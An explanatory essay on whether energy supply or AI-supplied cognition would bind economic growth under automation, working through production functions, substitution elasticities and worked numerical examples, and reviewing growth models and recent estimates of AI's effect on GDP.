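# Energy or Cognition: Which Input Would Limit AI-Driven Economic Growth?

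## What does it mean for an input to bind growth?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. The inputs to production are labour, capital (machines and buildings), land, materials and energy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) reports that growth in the United States has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and thinks that automating intelligence could well speed it up. How much it could speed up depends on which inputs are scarce. An input binds growth when its scarcity holds output down, so that more of it would raise output much more than more of the others would.

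One side holds that a shortage of human thinking has limited production. Machines can get cheaper, but nobody can manufacture new workers to run them, so the number of people limits how fast production can grow. AI that could do the cognition in a job (the deciding, designing and directing) would remove that limit, because factories can make computers and robots like any other goods. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calls human labour "the critical brake on physical production"; AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. The other side argues from physics that production means heating, moving, cutting or rearranging matter, and that useful energy determines how much of this an economy can do. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, in *Exergy economics*, trace this view to ecological economists, who study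 the economy as a physical system and hold that labour and capital add value only by harnessing flows of energy.

The literatures on energy and AI as inputs to growth seldom overlap. Lemoine (2025) observes in *Climbing the Energy Ladder* that research on growth from AI and robots generally ignores the energy that robots need. AI also needs energy, because the chips and data centres that provide its compute run on electricity.

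### From fuel to wheel

"Energy" in this argument can mean several different quantities, and a petrol car illustrates all of them. Energy itself is measured in joules and changes form but never disappears. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule a second. A car that burns six litres of petrol in an hour on the highway takes in about 190 million joules, a power of roughly 53 kilowatts. According to *Where the Energy Goes*, a page that Oak Ridge National Laboratory maintains for the US government, 22% to 30% of the energy reaches the wheels in highway driving, which is 12 to 16 kilowatts here. The engine loses 64% to 69%, mostly as heat, and the rest goes to the drivetrain, pumps and accessories. In stop-and-go city traffic, only 14% to 20% reaches the wheels.

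The lost heat is still energy, so the total still equals what was in the tank, but some exergy has been destroyed. Exergy is the part of energy that can do work. Nearly all the energy in petrol or motion is exergy, but hardly any of the energy in the lukewarm air behind a radiator is. Every real conversion destroys some exergy, by the second law of thermodynamics. Useful exergy is what remains after all the conversions, in the form of motion, heat, light or some other service.

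Economists who work with these quantities prefer to count useful exergy, because exergy lost in conversion produces nothing of value. Brockway and colleagues estimate that in China between 1971 and 2010, useful exergy grew about tenfold while primary exergy (the exergy in the coal, oil and other original sources) grew only fourfold, because conversion efficiency across the economy rose 2.5-fold. So useful exergy can grow even when the fuel supply is fixed, as long as efficiency can still improve.

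### Weights and substitution

Economists use a production function to describe the most that an economy can produce from given quantities of each input. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models with AI, starts from the standard form Y = F(K, L), in which output Y depends on capital K and labour L, and doubling both doubles output. This form leaves out energy, which standard accounts class as an intermediate good, something that the economy makes with capital and labour and then uses up.

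Growth accounting uses a production function to split output growth into contributions from each input. An input's contribution is its growth rate multiplied by its output elasticity, which is the percentage rise in output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Economists call the remaining growth the Solow residual and usually credit it to technology. Suppose that labour, capital and energy have elasticities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and that they grow by 1%, 3% and 2% a year. Together they account for 0.6 + 1.05 + 0.1 = 1.75 percentage points of growth. If output grew by 3%, the residual is 1.25 points. Energy contributes only 0.1 points, so leaving it out would barely change the result.

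Nobody observes an output elasticity directly. Standard theory equates it with the cost share, the part of total production cost spent on the input, because a firm in a competitive market keeps buying an input until the last unit adds exactly as much to the value of output as it costs. Energy makes up less than 5% of costs for most producers, as Brockway and colleagues note, so it gets a small weight. (The energy side rejects this step.)

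A weight of this kind describes small changes from an economy's current state. Analyzing very large changes also requires the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input replaces another. If energy becomes 1% cheaper relative to all other inputs, and firms respond by using 0.5% more of it relative to those inputs, σ is 0.5. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero because an extra left shoe is useless without an extra right one. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, and a fixed supply of one caps output no matter how much of the other is available. If σ is above 1, an economy could in principle do without one of them.

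### A worked example

Take an economy in which energy has a weight of 5% and all other inputs, AI labour included, have 95% between them. Write E for energy and X for the rest, and measure E, X and output Y as multiples of today's level. Economists commonly use a function in which σ stays constant:

$$Y = \left(0.05\,E^{\rho} + 0.95\,X^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

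Now hold energy at today's level and let everything else grow.

As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, $Y = E^{0.05}X^{0.95}$. A tenfold rise in X multiplies output by $10^{0.95}$, or about 8.9. Every further tenfold rise does the same, so output has no cap. The fixed energy supply slows growth only slightly.

At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes $Y = 1/(0.05/E + 0.95/X)$. A tenfold rise in X now gives 1/(0.05 + 0.095), or 6.9 times the output, which is not very far from 8.9. The effect of σ becomes clearer as X keeps growing, because the 0.95/X term shrinks towards zero while the 0.05 stays fixed, so output can never exceed 1/0.05 = 20 times today's. At σ = 0.1 the cap is about 1.4 times today's output, and the first tenfold rise in X already brings output very close to it.

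| Elasticity of substitution | Output after other inputs rise 10-fold | Output after they rise 100-fold | Cap on output | Energy's cost share after the 10-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 79 | none | 5% |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | nearly 100% |

For any σ below 1, the cap is $20^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$ times today's output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, arrive at the same expression in a model without energy. In their version, only people can do 5% of tasks, while machines become infinitely productive at the other 95%. They call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". The algebra is the same whichever input is scarce, so both sides of the dispute can use it. The cap is also very sensitive to σ, rising from 8,000 times today's output at 0.75 to about 500 billion times at 0.9. The energy side therefore has to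 show that σ is well below 1, because at values close to 1 the cap is too high to matter.

Energy can come to bind growth even if its share of costs is small today, as the last column of the table illustrates. At σ = 0.5, after the tenfold rise in the other inputs, energy's cost share is 0.05/0.145, or about 34%, and its price in units of output has risen nearly 48-fold. In this model the cost share is also the output elasticity, so 1% more energy would have added 0.05% to output at the start and would add 0.34% after the tenfold rise. Once the other inputs have grown 19-fold and output has reached ten times its original level, 1% more energy raises output as much as 1% more of all the other inputs combined. By then energy binds this economy, which it did not do at the start, although its supply never fell and the production function never changed.

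The limit on output depends on both the fixed energy supply and poor substitution. If energy also rises tenfold, output rises tenfold at every value of σ. Efficiency gains also ease the limit. Getting twice the useful exergy from the same fuel raises the cap in the middle row from 20 to 40.

### Necessary, scarce, capping

Someone who says that energy limits growth may mean that production requires it, that there is too little of it now, or that a lack of it will eventually stop output from rising. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

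The safest of these claims is that energy is necessary. Stern (2010), in *The Role of Energy in Economic Growth*, derives it from thermodynamics. Moving or transforming matter takes a minimum amount of energy, and doing so in finite time takes more than the minimum. All production involves such work, so no amount of intelligence can remove the need for energy. Stern also considers theories incomplete if they explain growth by energy supply alone and ignore knowledge and institutions.

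An input can be necessary without capping output. In the worked example at σ = 1, an economy without energy produces nothing, but one with a small, fixed supply of energy can grow forever. Stern and Kander (2011), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, treat this as a reason to reject σ = 1. Physics suggests that any given level of output requires a minimum amount of energy, and a function with σ below 1 has such a minimum built in (at σ = 0.5, a twentieth of a unit of energy for each unit of output). The argument is strong for a tonne of steel but less clear for a unit of GDP, which measures value rather than physical quantity. Even where a minimum exists, it may be far below what economies use now.

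Energy can be scarce in one time and place and abundant in another. The signs of scarcity are a high price, a large share of costs, and output that rises strongly when more energy is supplied. By Stern and Kander's figures, energy in Sweden cost 90% of GDP or more in 1800 and costs close to 10% today. This is the reverse of the worked example, since energy became abundant relative to the other inputs and its share of costs fell. They suggest that this abundance is probably why growth theorists could leave energy out of their models, implicitly assuming that supply would expand as needed. That assumption worked well enough for the late twentieth century, but we cannot infer from today's cost share whether it would hold in an economy with ten or a hundred times as much labour, most of it artificial. Similarly, a company that has its chips and is waiting for a grid connection faces a real shortage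 of power, but we cannot conclude from that shortage alone that power will be scarce in the long run.

The claim that energy will cap growth needs the most support, because it requires that other inputs be poor substitutes for energy, that efficiency gains run out, and that the energy supply be unable to keep up. Whether supply can keep up depends on where the energy comes from. An economy that burns wood depends on a fixed area of land. Solar panels, however, are manufactured, and Lemoine shows that under some conditions an economy can use their output to make more panels, so that energy drives growth instead of slowing it.

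### Levels, rates and delays

"Capping growth" can mean limiting the level of output or limiting its growth rate. With a fixed energy supply and σ below 1, output has a maximum level, and growth falls toward zero as the economy approaches it. If the energy supply instead grows by, say, 3% a year forever, output has no maximum, but energy limits how fast it can grow. Trammell and Korinek state the general rule that when inputs are strong complements and grow at different speeds, output growth converges to that of the slowest-growing input, and that input's share of output converges to 100%.

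Convergence can take a long time, though, and output can grow a great deal in the meantime. In the example with σ = 0.5, if energy grows by 3% a year and everything else by 30%, output grows by about 28% in the first year, 16% in the thirteenth and 7% in the twentieth, and its growth then slows gradually towards 3%. By the end of the twentieth year, output is about 31 times its starting level. It could then be true both that energy had ended the boom and that the boom had transformed the world before energy mattered much.

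An input can bind growth as a delay or as a ceiling. A delay is a limit that time and effort remove, such as the years it takes to build power stations and transmission lines. A ceiling is a limit that no amount of building would lift, such as a minimum energy requirement combined with a fixed maximum supply. Jones treats weak links as delays, with the large gains from AI arriving only once the vast majority of them have been automated. Binder also treats them as delays. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Binder expects the remaining task to have been automated by then.

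Prices help to tell the two apart. In the worked example, the price of energy rises to nearly 48 times its earlier level, which would give anyone who could build a power plant a strong reason to build one. If supply still failed to grow, the obstacle would have to be physical or political. Recurring delays can still limit growth, however. If every doubling of the energy supply takes four years, supply grows by about 19% a year, and when inputs are strong complements, output cannot grow faster than that for long.

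## Why might AI that does human work make growth explosive?

The case for explosive growth (world output growing by about 30% a year or more) is that if AI and robots could do people's work, an economy could build more labour. Under that assumption, standard growth models predict growth roughly ten times faster than today's. These models mostly leave out energy, but the same equations show how much growth would slow if it depended on an input that more spending could not increase.

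### Why growth is slow when people do the work

Suppose labour has an output elasticity of 0.65 and capital 0.35, and an economy doubles its machines while its workforce stays the same. Output rises by a factor of $2^{0.35}$, or about 27%. If people save a constant share of output, investment also rises by 27%, but twice as many machines now wear out each year. Each further round of investment adds less, until all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines. Trammell and Korinek explain that if capital and labour are complements, the fixed workforce caps output however much people save.

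Output per person has kept growing because better technology makes each worker more productive. But people do the research that improves technology, and sustaining growth takes more and more of them. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant.

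Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Labour was accumulable for most of history because more food let the population grow. More people then had more ideas, which raised output again. In the data Davidson uses, growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. From about 1880, however, people in richer countries had fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output no longer led to more people, and growth in output per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year.

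The evidence for this account is thin. Michael Kremer compared five isolated regions and found, as the theory predicts, that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. But five regions are a small sample, and Davidson points out that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia. Most work on very long-run growth instead emphasises a single change around the Industrial Revolution, which is also when coal came into wide use.

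### What changes when output can buy labour

If AI could replace people in both production and research, more output would again lead to more labour, and so to more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, describe this feedback with two equations:

$$Y = A K^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi} I_A^{\lambda}$$

In the equation for production, $K$ is everything that output can buy, which now includes AI workers as well as machines and buildings. $A$ is the level of technology, and $\beta$ is the output elasticity of $K$. The equation for ideas gives the growth rate of technology, which rises with research spending $I_A$ and falls as $A$ rises, because ideas get harder to find.

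Technology can grow at a steady rate only if research spending grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research. If spending grows by 10% a year, technology can keep growing at $\lambda/\phi$ times 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu take $\lambda/\phi$ to be about 0.32, based on Bloom and colleagues' work, so technology would grow by about 3.2% a year.

Now let $K$ also grow by 10% a year. When people do the work, $\beta$ is about 0.35, and output grows by 3.2 + 3.5 = 6.7%. Output is growing more slowly than the investment that it has to pay for, so investment slows and growth fades. When AI does the work, doubling everything in $K$ doubles output, so $\beta$ is 1. Output then grows by 3.2 + 10 = 13.2%, which pays for faster investment, and growth accelerates. The general condition for acceleration is

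$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi} + \beta > 1$$

With $\lambda/\phi$ at 0.32, any $\beta$ above 0.68 satisfies the condition. Taken literally, the equations then imply that output becomes infinite at a finite date. That cannot happen, so something outside the equations must eventually prevent it.

Growth could be explosive even without new ideas. If $\beta$ is 1 and technology stays fixed, output is $AK$, and an economy that invests a share $s$ of its output grows at the constant rate $sA$. That rate depends on how much AI workers cost. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that with 20% of output invested, growth reaches 30% a year if an AI system that does the work of an average American costs no more than about $15,000. They estimated that the actual cost was also $15,000, assuming that AI needs as much computation as the human brain does by a common estimate. If it needed ten times as much, growth would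 not have been explosive at 2023 prices, though they expected the price of computing to keep halving about every two and a half years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

Erdil and Besiroglu include energy in their estimate. They assume that a $30,000 chip uses another $30,000 of energy over three years, a deliberately cautious figure that makes energy half the cost of an AI worker. On these numbers, if the price of energy tripled, an AI worker would cost twice as much, and the economy would have to invest 32% of its output to grow by 30% a year. They also assume that prices stay fixed however many AI workers the economy builds. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it rules out the shortage expected by people who think energy would limit growth.

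Robots must also be able to build robots. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which robots can do every job in ordinary production, but making robots still takes human labour. Robots then raise the maximum level of output without producing lasting growth. Growth continues only if a unit of robot labour, given plenty of capital, can make more than one new unit.

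Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. After reviewing nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not (a probability between 33% and 66%) if AI can do most or all human work.

### Inputs that output cannot buy

One of the nine objections is that land, energy or some kinds of capital might not grow with investment. Doubling only the other inputs would then less than double output. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that limited resources must eventually stop growth, but ask whether this would happen before growth reached 30% a year. Under their condition, inputs that investment cannot increase could have a combined elasticity of up to 0.32 without preventing acceleration. If energy were the only such input and had an elasticity of 0.05, $\beta$ would still be 0.95.

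But energy's elasticity could rise above 0.05. In the earlier example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a fixed energy supply, energy's elasticity exceeds 0.32 once the other inputs have grown about ninefold. If those inputs grew by 30% a year, that would take a little over eight years. Growth would still be fast then, but it would no longer be accelerating.

Even if the elasticity of output with respect to a fixed input is constant, its size strongly affects growth. Robin Hanson's 2001 model, which Trammell and Korinek simplify, includes a fixed supply of land. If land has elasticity $w$ and technology makes capital more effective at rate $g$, a fully automated economy grows at $g(1-w)/w$. That is 19 times $g$ when $w$ is 0.05, but only 9 times $g$ when it is 0.10. In Hanson's fuller version, growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year when robots become cheap enough to replace workers.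 Any other input in fixed supply, including energy, would enter the formula the same way.

In reply, Erdil and Besiroglu first estimate that growth has accelerated roughly thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and that population growth was the only new bottleneck to appear. A statistical rule for rare events then gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth accelerates tenfold again. After considering land, energy and capital individually, they put the chance that a bottleneck blocks this acceleration well below 40%.

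Past accelerations in growth suggest that an economy can escape an energy limit when a better source is available, but not that energy never limits growth. The Industrial Revolution ran on coal, which earlier economies had barely used. Stern and Kander's estimate of what energy cost Sweden in 1800 suggests that energy did limit growth before the new fuels arrived. Past growth was also too slow to show much about how fast energy supply can expand. If energy supply could never grow faster than 10% a year, nobody would have noticed while output grew by 0.3% or 3%.

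Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as evidence of how fast an economy can grow. Its economy grew by about 10% a year for a sustained period and by about 15% at its fastest, so explosive growth would require only a doubling of that top rate, with AI helping to expand the capital stock. But China could copy machines and methods that already existed elsewhere, and it greatly expanded its energy supply. Brockway and colleagues estimated that China's useful exergy rose tenfold, which works out to about 6% a year. China is therefore a good precedent for expanding energy and output together, but a weak one for 30% growth, which would require useful exergy to grow several times faster unless each unit of output needed much less of it.

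They are less worried about the amount of energy available. They estimate that about a thousand times as much solar energy reaches the Earth as people use, and that people have built on only 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even without efficiency gains, output could grow about a hundredfold, which takes roughly 18 years at 30% a year. They conclude that these limits permit explosive growth if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less. This argument shows that there is enough sunlight, but it doesn't show that anyone could build the equipment to collect it in time.

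An appendix on investment delays comes closer to that problem. Its equations are

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \eta\,(sY - I), \qquad Y = AK$$

Here $I$ is the investment that becomes new capital, $sY$ is what people save, and $1/\eta$ is the average delay between the two. Without delays, the economy grows at a rate of $sA$. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays block explosive growth only if investment adjusts much more slowly than the economy grows. They expect delays of a few years, which might cut growth to about 60% of the rate without delays, and they consider this effect small compared with the other uncertainties.

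Delays can keep growth below the 30% threshold. In the appendix's equations, an economy that would grow by 30% a year without delays grows by about 16% with an average delay of five years, and by 13% with ten. To reach 30% with a five-year delay, it would need to be able to grow by 75% without one. Delays of this kind never stop growth, and chips may arrive quickly enough to avoid the worst of them. If power stations and transmission lines take much longer, energy could slow growth more.

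Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely (a probability of 10% to 33%) that inputs of this kind would prevent explosive growth. They are not quite consistent about energy, which they treat here as something that investment might fail to increase but list among the inputs that investment can increase when they explain why labour is special. The second view is reasonable for solar panels and power stations. If it still holds when energy supply must grow very quickly, energy is part of $K$ and most of the objection disappears.

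### Weak links

Economists who doubt that growth will explode mostly point to tasks that AI will take over late or never. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this argument in 2019. When tasks are complements, those that machines do well become cheap and take a shrinking share of spending, so growth comes to depend on essential tasks that improve slowly. In their model, growth can stay steady even when nearly everything is automated, although it can still explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

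To quantify this argument, Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all paid work, their stand-in for cognitive tasks, which accounts for a third of GDP. Output rises by only 18% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, and by 50% if it is 0.5. By these figures, unlimited cognition adds surprisingly little to output if people still have to do the physical work, so the case for explosive growth depends heavily on robots.

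The 18% figure holds only if nothing else changes. Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar formula but let workers and machines move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Applied to the same third of the economy, their formula gives a gain of about 78%, if those workers and machines do the new tasks equally well. In their own example, 90% of tasks are automated at an elasticity of 0.5, and output rises a hundredfold. So the two papers differ less about the mathematics than about how much AI will automate and how easily tasks substitute for one another.

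Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If machines keep improving relative to workers as they have across American private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether AI eventually automates everything or leaves 3% of tasks to people. If machines across the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

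These results depend on a measure of past automation that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic" because they obtained it by querying ChatGPT. Halving the measured rate of automation cuts their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The timing of future automation is also disputed. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) expects automation to happen earlier than Jones allows, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. In other recent models, including those published in 2025 by Epoch AI and by a group that includes Davidson and Korinek, growth could also become explosive when AI automates both production and research.

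Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is far lower. He suggests that AI will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, leaving output about 1% higher. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the empirical choices behind this figure and arrived at 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade. Both forecasts cover AI's near-term effect, so they do not contradict a claim about what would happen if AI could do nearly all work.

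Samuel Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) objects to the whole method because, in the simplest models, growth fades if $\beta$ is slightly below 1 and output becomes infinite if it is slightly above. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition is less fragile, since it holds for any $\beta$ above 0.68. Davidson argues that most models of steady exponential growth have the same problem, since they need some parameter to have exactly the right value, so it is steady growth that is hard to explain.

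Hammond's doubt about the 0.32 is more serious. Hammond expects the return on research to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. Acceleration would then require $\beta$ to exceed 1, although the economy could still grow at the constant rate $sA$, which might be very high. Hammond also asks who would buy all the output. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that even if a lack of buyers held back measured GDP, energy use and chip production could still grow explosively.

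Hammond expects AI to speed up growth as earlier general-purpose technologies did, but not to a sustained 30%. The evidence is Thomas Philippon's finding that American productivity growth has had only one break in 130 years, around 1930, after the large-scale adoption of electricity.

### What AI has added to output so far

AI's clearest effect on measured output has come from building data centres. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He cautioned that without the investment boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other sectors grow.

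The newer estimates are much smaller because they subtract imports. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what GDP would have been without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumes that three quarters of this extra spending went on imports. The buildout had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when combined with the accompanying stock market boom.

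*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in that quarter, while investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%. Using revised data, Menzie Chinn calculates in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that AI-related investment and AI-related imports made contributions of about equal size. Since imports are subtracted in calculating GDP, the two roughly cancel out.

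All these figures measure spending on AI, but the feedback in the growth models depends on the work that AI does. Furman describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the estimate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper completed mostly in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find only small effects on productivity so far. They attribute the pickup in American productivity growth in recent years mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, but they expect AI to have large and persistent effects later.

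AI's small effects on growth today are consistent with either an explosion later or weak links that hold growth back permanently. Trammell and Korinek summarise a test that William Nordhaus proposed for whether an explosion is approaching. If capital is starting to replace labour on a large scale, both the growth rate and capital's share of income should rise. Nordhaus found in 2020 that the evidence on balance did not support this. In Jones and Tonetti's data for private business, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, but this rise came too early for generative AI to have caused much of it.

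## What happens when energy is put into models of an automated economy?

The simplest way to include energy is to add it to the production function of a fully automated economy. Suppose that machines do all the work, so that labour becomes part of capital $K$, and that output also needs energy $E$:

$$Y = A K^{1-\gamma} E^{\gamma}$$

Here $A$ is technology and $\gamma$ is the output elasticity of energy. If people save a constant share of output, capital and output end up growing at the same rate, $g_Y$. With technology growing at $g_A$ and energy at $g_E$,

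$$g_Y = g_A + (1-\gamma)\,g_Y + \gamma\, g_E \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_Y = \frac{g_A}{\gamma} + g_E$$

If technology improves by 1% a year and the energy supply stays fixed, output grows by 20% a year when γ is 0.05, but by only 2% when γ is 0.5. The difference comes from reinvestment. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, and saving then raises capital by 1%. When γ is 0.05, the extra capital raises output by another 0.95%, which leads to more saving and capital, and these rounds of growth add up to 20%. When γ is 0.5, each round is half the size of the one before, so they add up to 2%.

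Trammell and Korinek derive the same formula for an economy with a fixed supply of land. Hanson's version gave 19 times the growth of technology instead of 20 because technology in his model improves only capital. Growth in the energy supply adds to output growth one for one, so if energy grew by 3% a year, the two results would be 23% and 5%.

The formula gives the long-run growth rate, which an economy can take decades to reach. Suppose capital is growing by 30% a year when automation begins, 5% of capital wears out each year, and the energy supply is fixed. If energy's weight, γ, is 0.05, output grows by 29.5% a year at first and by 28% after ten years. If γ is 0.5, output grows by 16% at first and by 6.5% after ten years. So a fixed energy supply would hardly slow the first decade of a boom if energy's weight were small, but would slow growth from the start if it were large.

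These results are illustrative, and a forecast would depend on the value of γ and on substitution. The 0.05 figure comes from energy's share of costs, and economists who study past growth disagree about whether the true elasticity is several times larger. The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which Trammell and Korinek choose as a middle case. They think a hard cap from a complement in fixed supply is unlikely in the foreseeable future, because natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that share isn't appreciably rising.

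The formula also takes energy growth as given, although an economy growing by 20% a year would surely build more power stations. If energy grew as fast as output, no constant growth rate would satisfy the equation, and growth would accelerate as long as technology improved. A useful model therefore has to account for where energy comes from and what producing it requires.

### Physical action and instructions

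Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, start from physics instead of the usual division between capital and labour. Producing anything takes physical action, which uses energy, and instructions for that action, which are information. They call whatever performs the action "hardware" and whatever supplies the instructions "software":

$$Y = F(X, S), \qquad X = \zeta N + K, \qquad S = A\,(hN + \psi\chi K)$$

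Hardware $X$ is the physical labour of $N$ people plus physical capital $K$. Software $S$ is human cognitive work plus digital software. Human cognitive work depends on people's skill $h$, while digital software depends on program performance $\psi$ and the compute available to run the programs, $\chi K$, where $\chi$ is the share of physical capital that is compute. Technological knowledge $A$ improves both human cognitive work and digital software.

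Motors can replace muscles and programs can replace brains, but production needs both physical action ($X$) and instructions ($S$). Constructing a building, for example, takes a crane to lift the beams and instructions for operating it. If either $X$ or $S$ is zero, output is zero, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1.

Compute appears in both equations. A data centre is a physical machine, so it counts as hardware. But because copying a program costs almost nothing, compute also determines how much digital software the economy can run. When Growiec summarised the paper in a blog post, *The Hardware-Software Framework*, one reader objected that software is never really disembodied. The equations partly account for this, because digital software can grow only with more compute or better programs.

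Under partial automation, some essential cognitive tasks still need people. Human thinking then limits output however much compute the economy has, and growth depends on technology that makes thinkers more productive. Growiec and colleagues expect growth in that case to stay near today's 2–3% a year, or to slow gradually if ideas keep getting harder to find.

Under full automation, digital software can replace all human cognitive work. Software improves with technology and multiplies with compute, so instructions become abundant and hardware becomes scarce. As the technology level $A$ rises without limit, output per unit of hardware approaches a constant, so output can grow only as fast as hardware does. Growiec and colleagues conclude that economic growth would eventually match the growth of compute, which they estimate at 20–30% a year if past trends continue.

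That range is an extrapolation, not a result of the model. The paper also cites an estimate that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year, but compute grew quickly while it was a small part of the economy and could take a rising share of investment. Once compute limits the growth of the rest of the economy, it can grow only as fast as total saving allows. In the model's limit, growth equals the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation, which need not be 20% or more.

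Better technology improves only the instructions here, so it lacks the multiplying effect it had in the first formula. Growiec and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that physical work can vary in amount but not in quality. Machines can use energy more efficiently, but thermodynamics sets minimums for how much they need, including one for computation known as Landauer's principle. For the economy to grow faster than compute, it would need a new kind of hardware, perhaps with a new energy source.

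They also fitted the model to American data for 1968–2019, when software grew by 3.5% a year and hardware by 1.8%. Their preferred elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.83. With their other parameters, and with hardware fixed at its average level for the period, a hundredfold increase in software would multiply output by about 8, and an infinite increase would multiply it by about 61. This suggests that cognition alone could raise output a great deal before hardware limited further growth. The evidence for 0.83 is weak, though, because they chose the parameters to reproduce a few broad facts about growth and wages instead of estimating them directly.

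The argument begins with energy, but the equations contain no energy supply. Growiec and colleagues assume that energy, raw materials and data are so cheap and abundant that they never become a bottleneck, and leave it to later research to relax this assumption. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that compute and energy have to be separate inputs, where compute is the capacity to process information and energy keeps compute and robots running. The separation matters if there is too little electricity to run the existing chips, because adding more chips would then not increase output.

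A small extension of the hardware–software model assumes that every machine needs a certain amount of energy to run. The hardware in use then can't exceed the energy supply divided by that amount. If factories could increase the stock of machines by 30% a year, but the energy supply grew by 10% and efficiency improved by 3%, hardware in use, and eventually output, could grow by only about 13% a year.

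### Firewood, coal, oil and sunlight

Lemoine models the energy supply itself. *Climbing the Energy Ladder* uses a Cobb–Douglas production function with labour, capital and energy:

$$Y = A\, L^{\alpha_L} K^{\alpha_K} E^{\alpha_E}, \qquad \alpha_L + \alpha_K + \alpha_E = 1$$

To isolate the effect of energy, Lemoine mostly holds technology constant. What happens to output per person then depends on how the economy obtains its energy.

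When energy comes from biomass, people use labour and capital to harvest a fixed area of land. As the population grows, each person has less land and therefore less energy, and output per person falls unless technology improves quickly enough. If energy had a weight of 0.5 in output, land had a weight of 0.5 in producing energy, and population grew by 1% a year, technology would have to improve by 0.25% a year to keep output per person constant.

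Coal removes this drag, as long as new seams are plentiful. A larger population can open and work more mines, so the energy supply grows as fast as the population. Any improvement in technology, however small, then raises living standards. But coal alone can't raise output per person, because mining and all other production still need workers. If capital and energy per person both grew by 1% while labour per person stayed the same, output per person would grow by less than 1%, which is too little to keep capital growing at that rate.

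Oil differs from coal because the flow from a well depends on underground pressure. Drilling takes labour, capital and energy, but sending more workers to a producing well yields no more oil. Output per person can still hold steady. It falls if energy is hard to replace in drilling and each well yields too little to power enough new drilling. It can also fall if energy easily replaces other inputs and wells are very productive, because the economy then drills so fast that it uses up deposits before it finds new ones.

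Solar panels resemble oil wells in that they need inputs at the start and then deliver energy for years. The difference is that factories make panels, whereas explorers have to find oil. The stock of panels $R$ and the energy they supply follow

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = F(L_R, K_R, E_R) - \lambda R, \qquad E = Q_S R$$

where $L_R$, $K_R$ and $E_R$ are the labour, capital and energy that go into making panels, $\lambda$ is the rate at which panels degrade and $Q_S$ is the energy that each panel supplies. There is no stock of land or deposits in these equations to run out.

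Only this kind of energy can make output per person grow without new technology. Energy can be used to make more solar panels, but not more land for biomass, miners for coal or deposits for oil. This can drive growth only if the supply of people doesn't limit panel production, so either energy must be able to replace the other inputs or robots must do the work.

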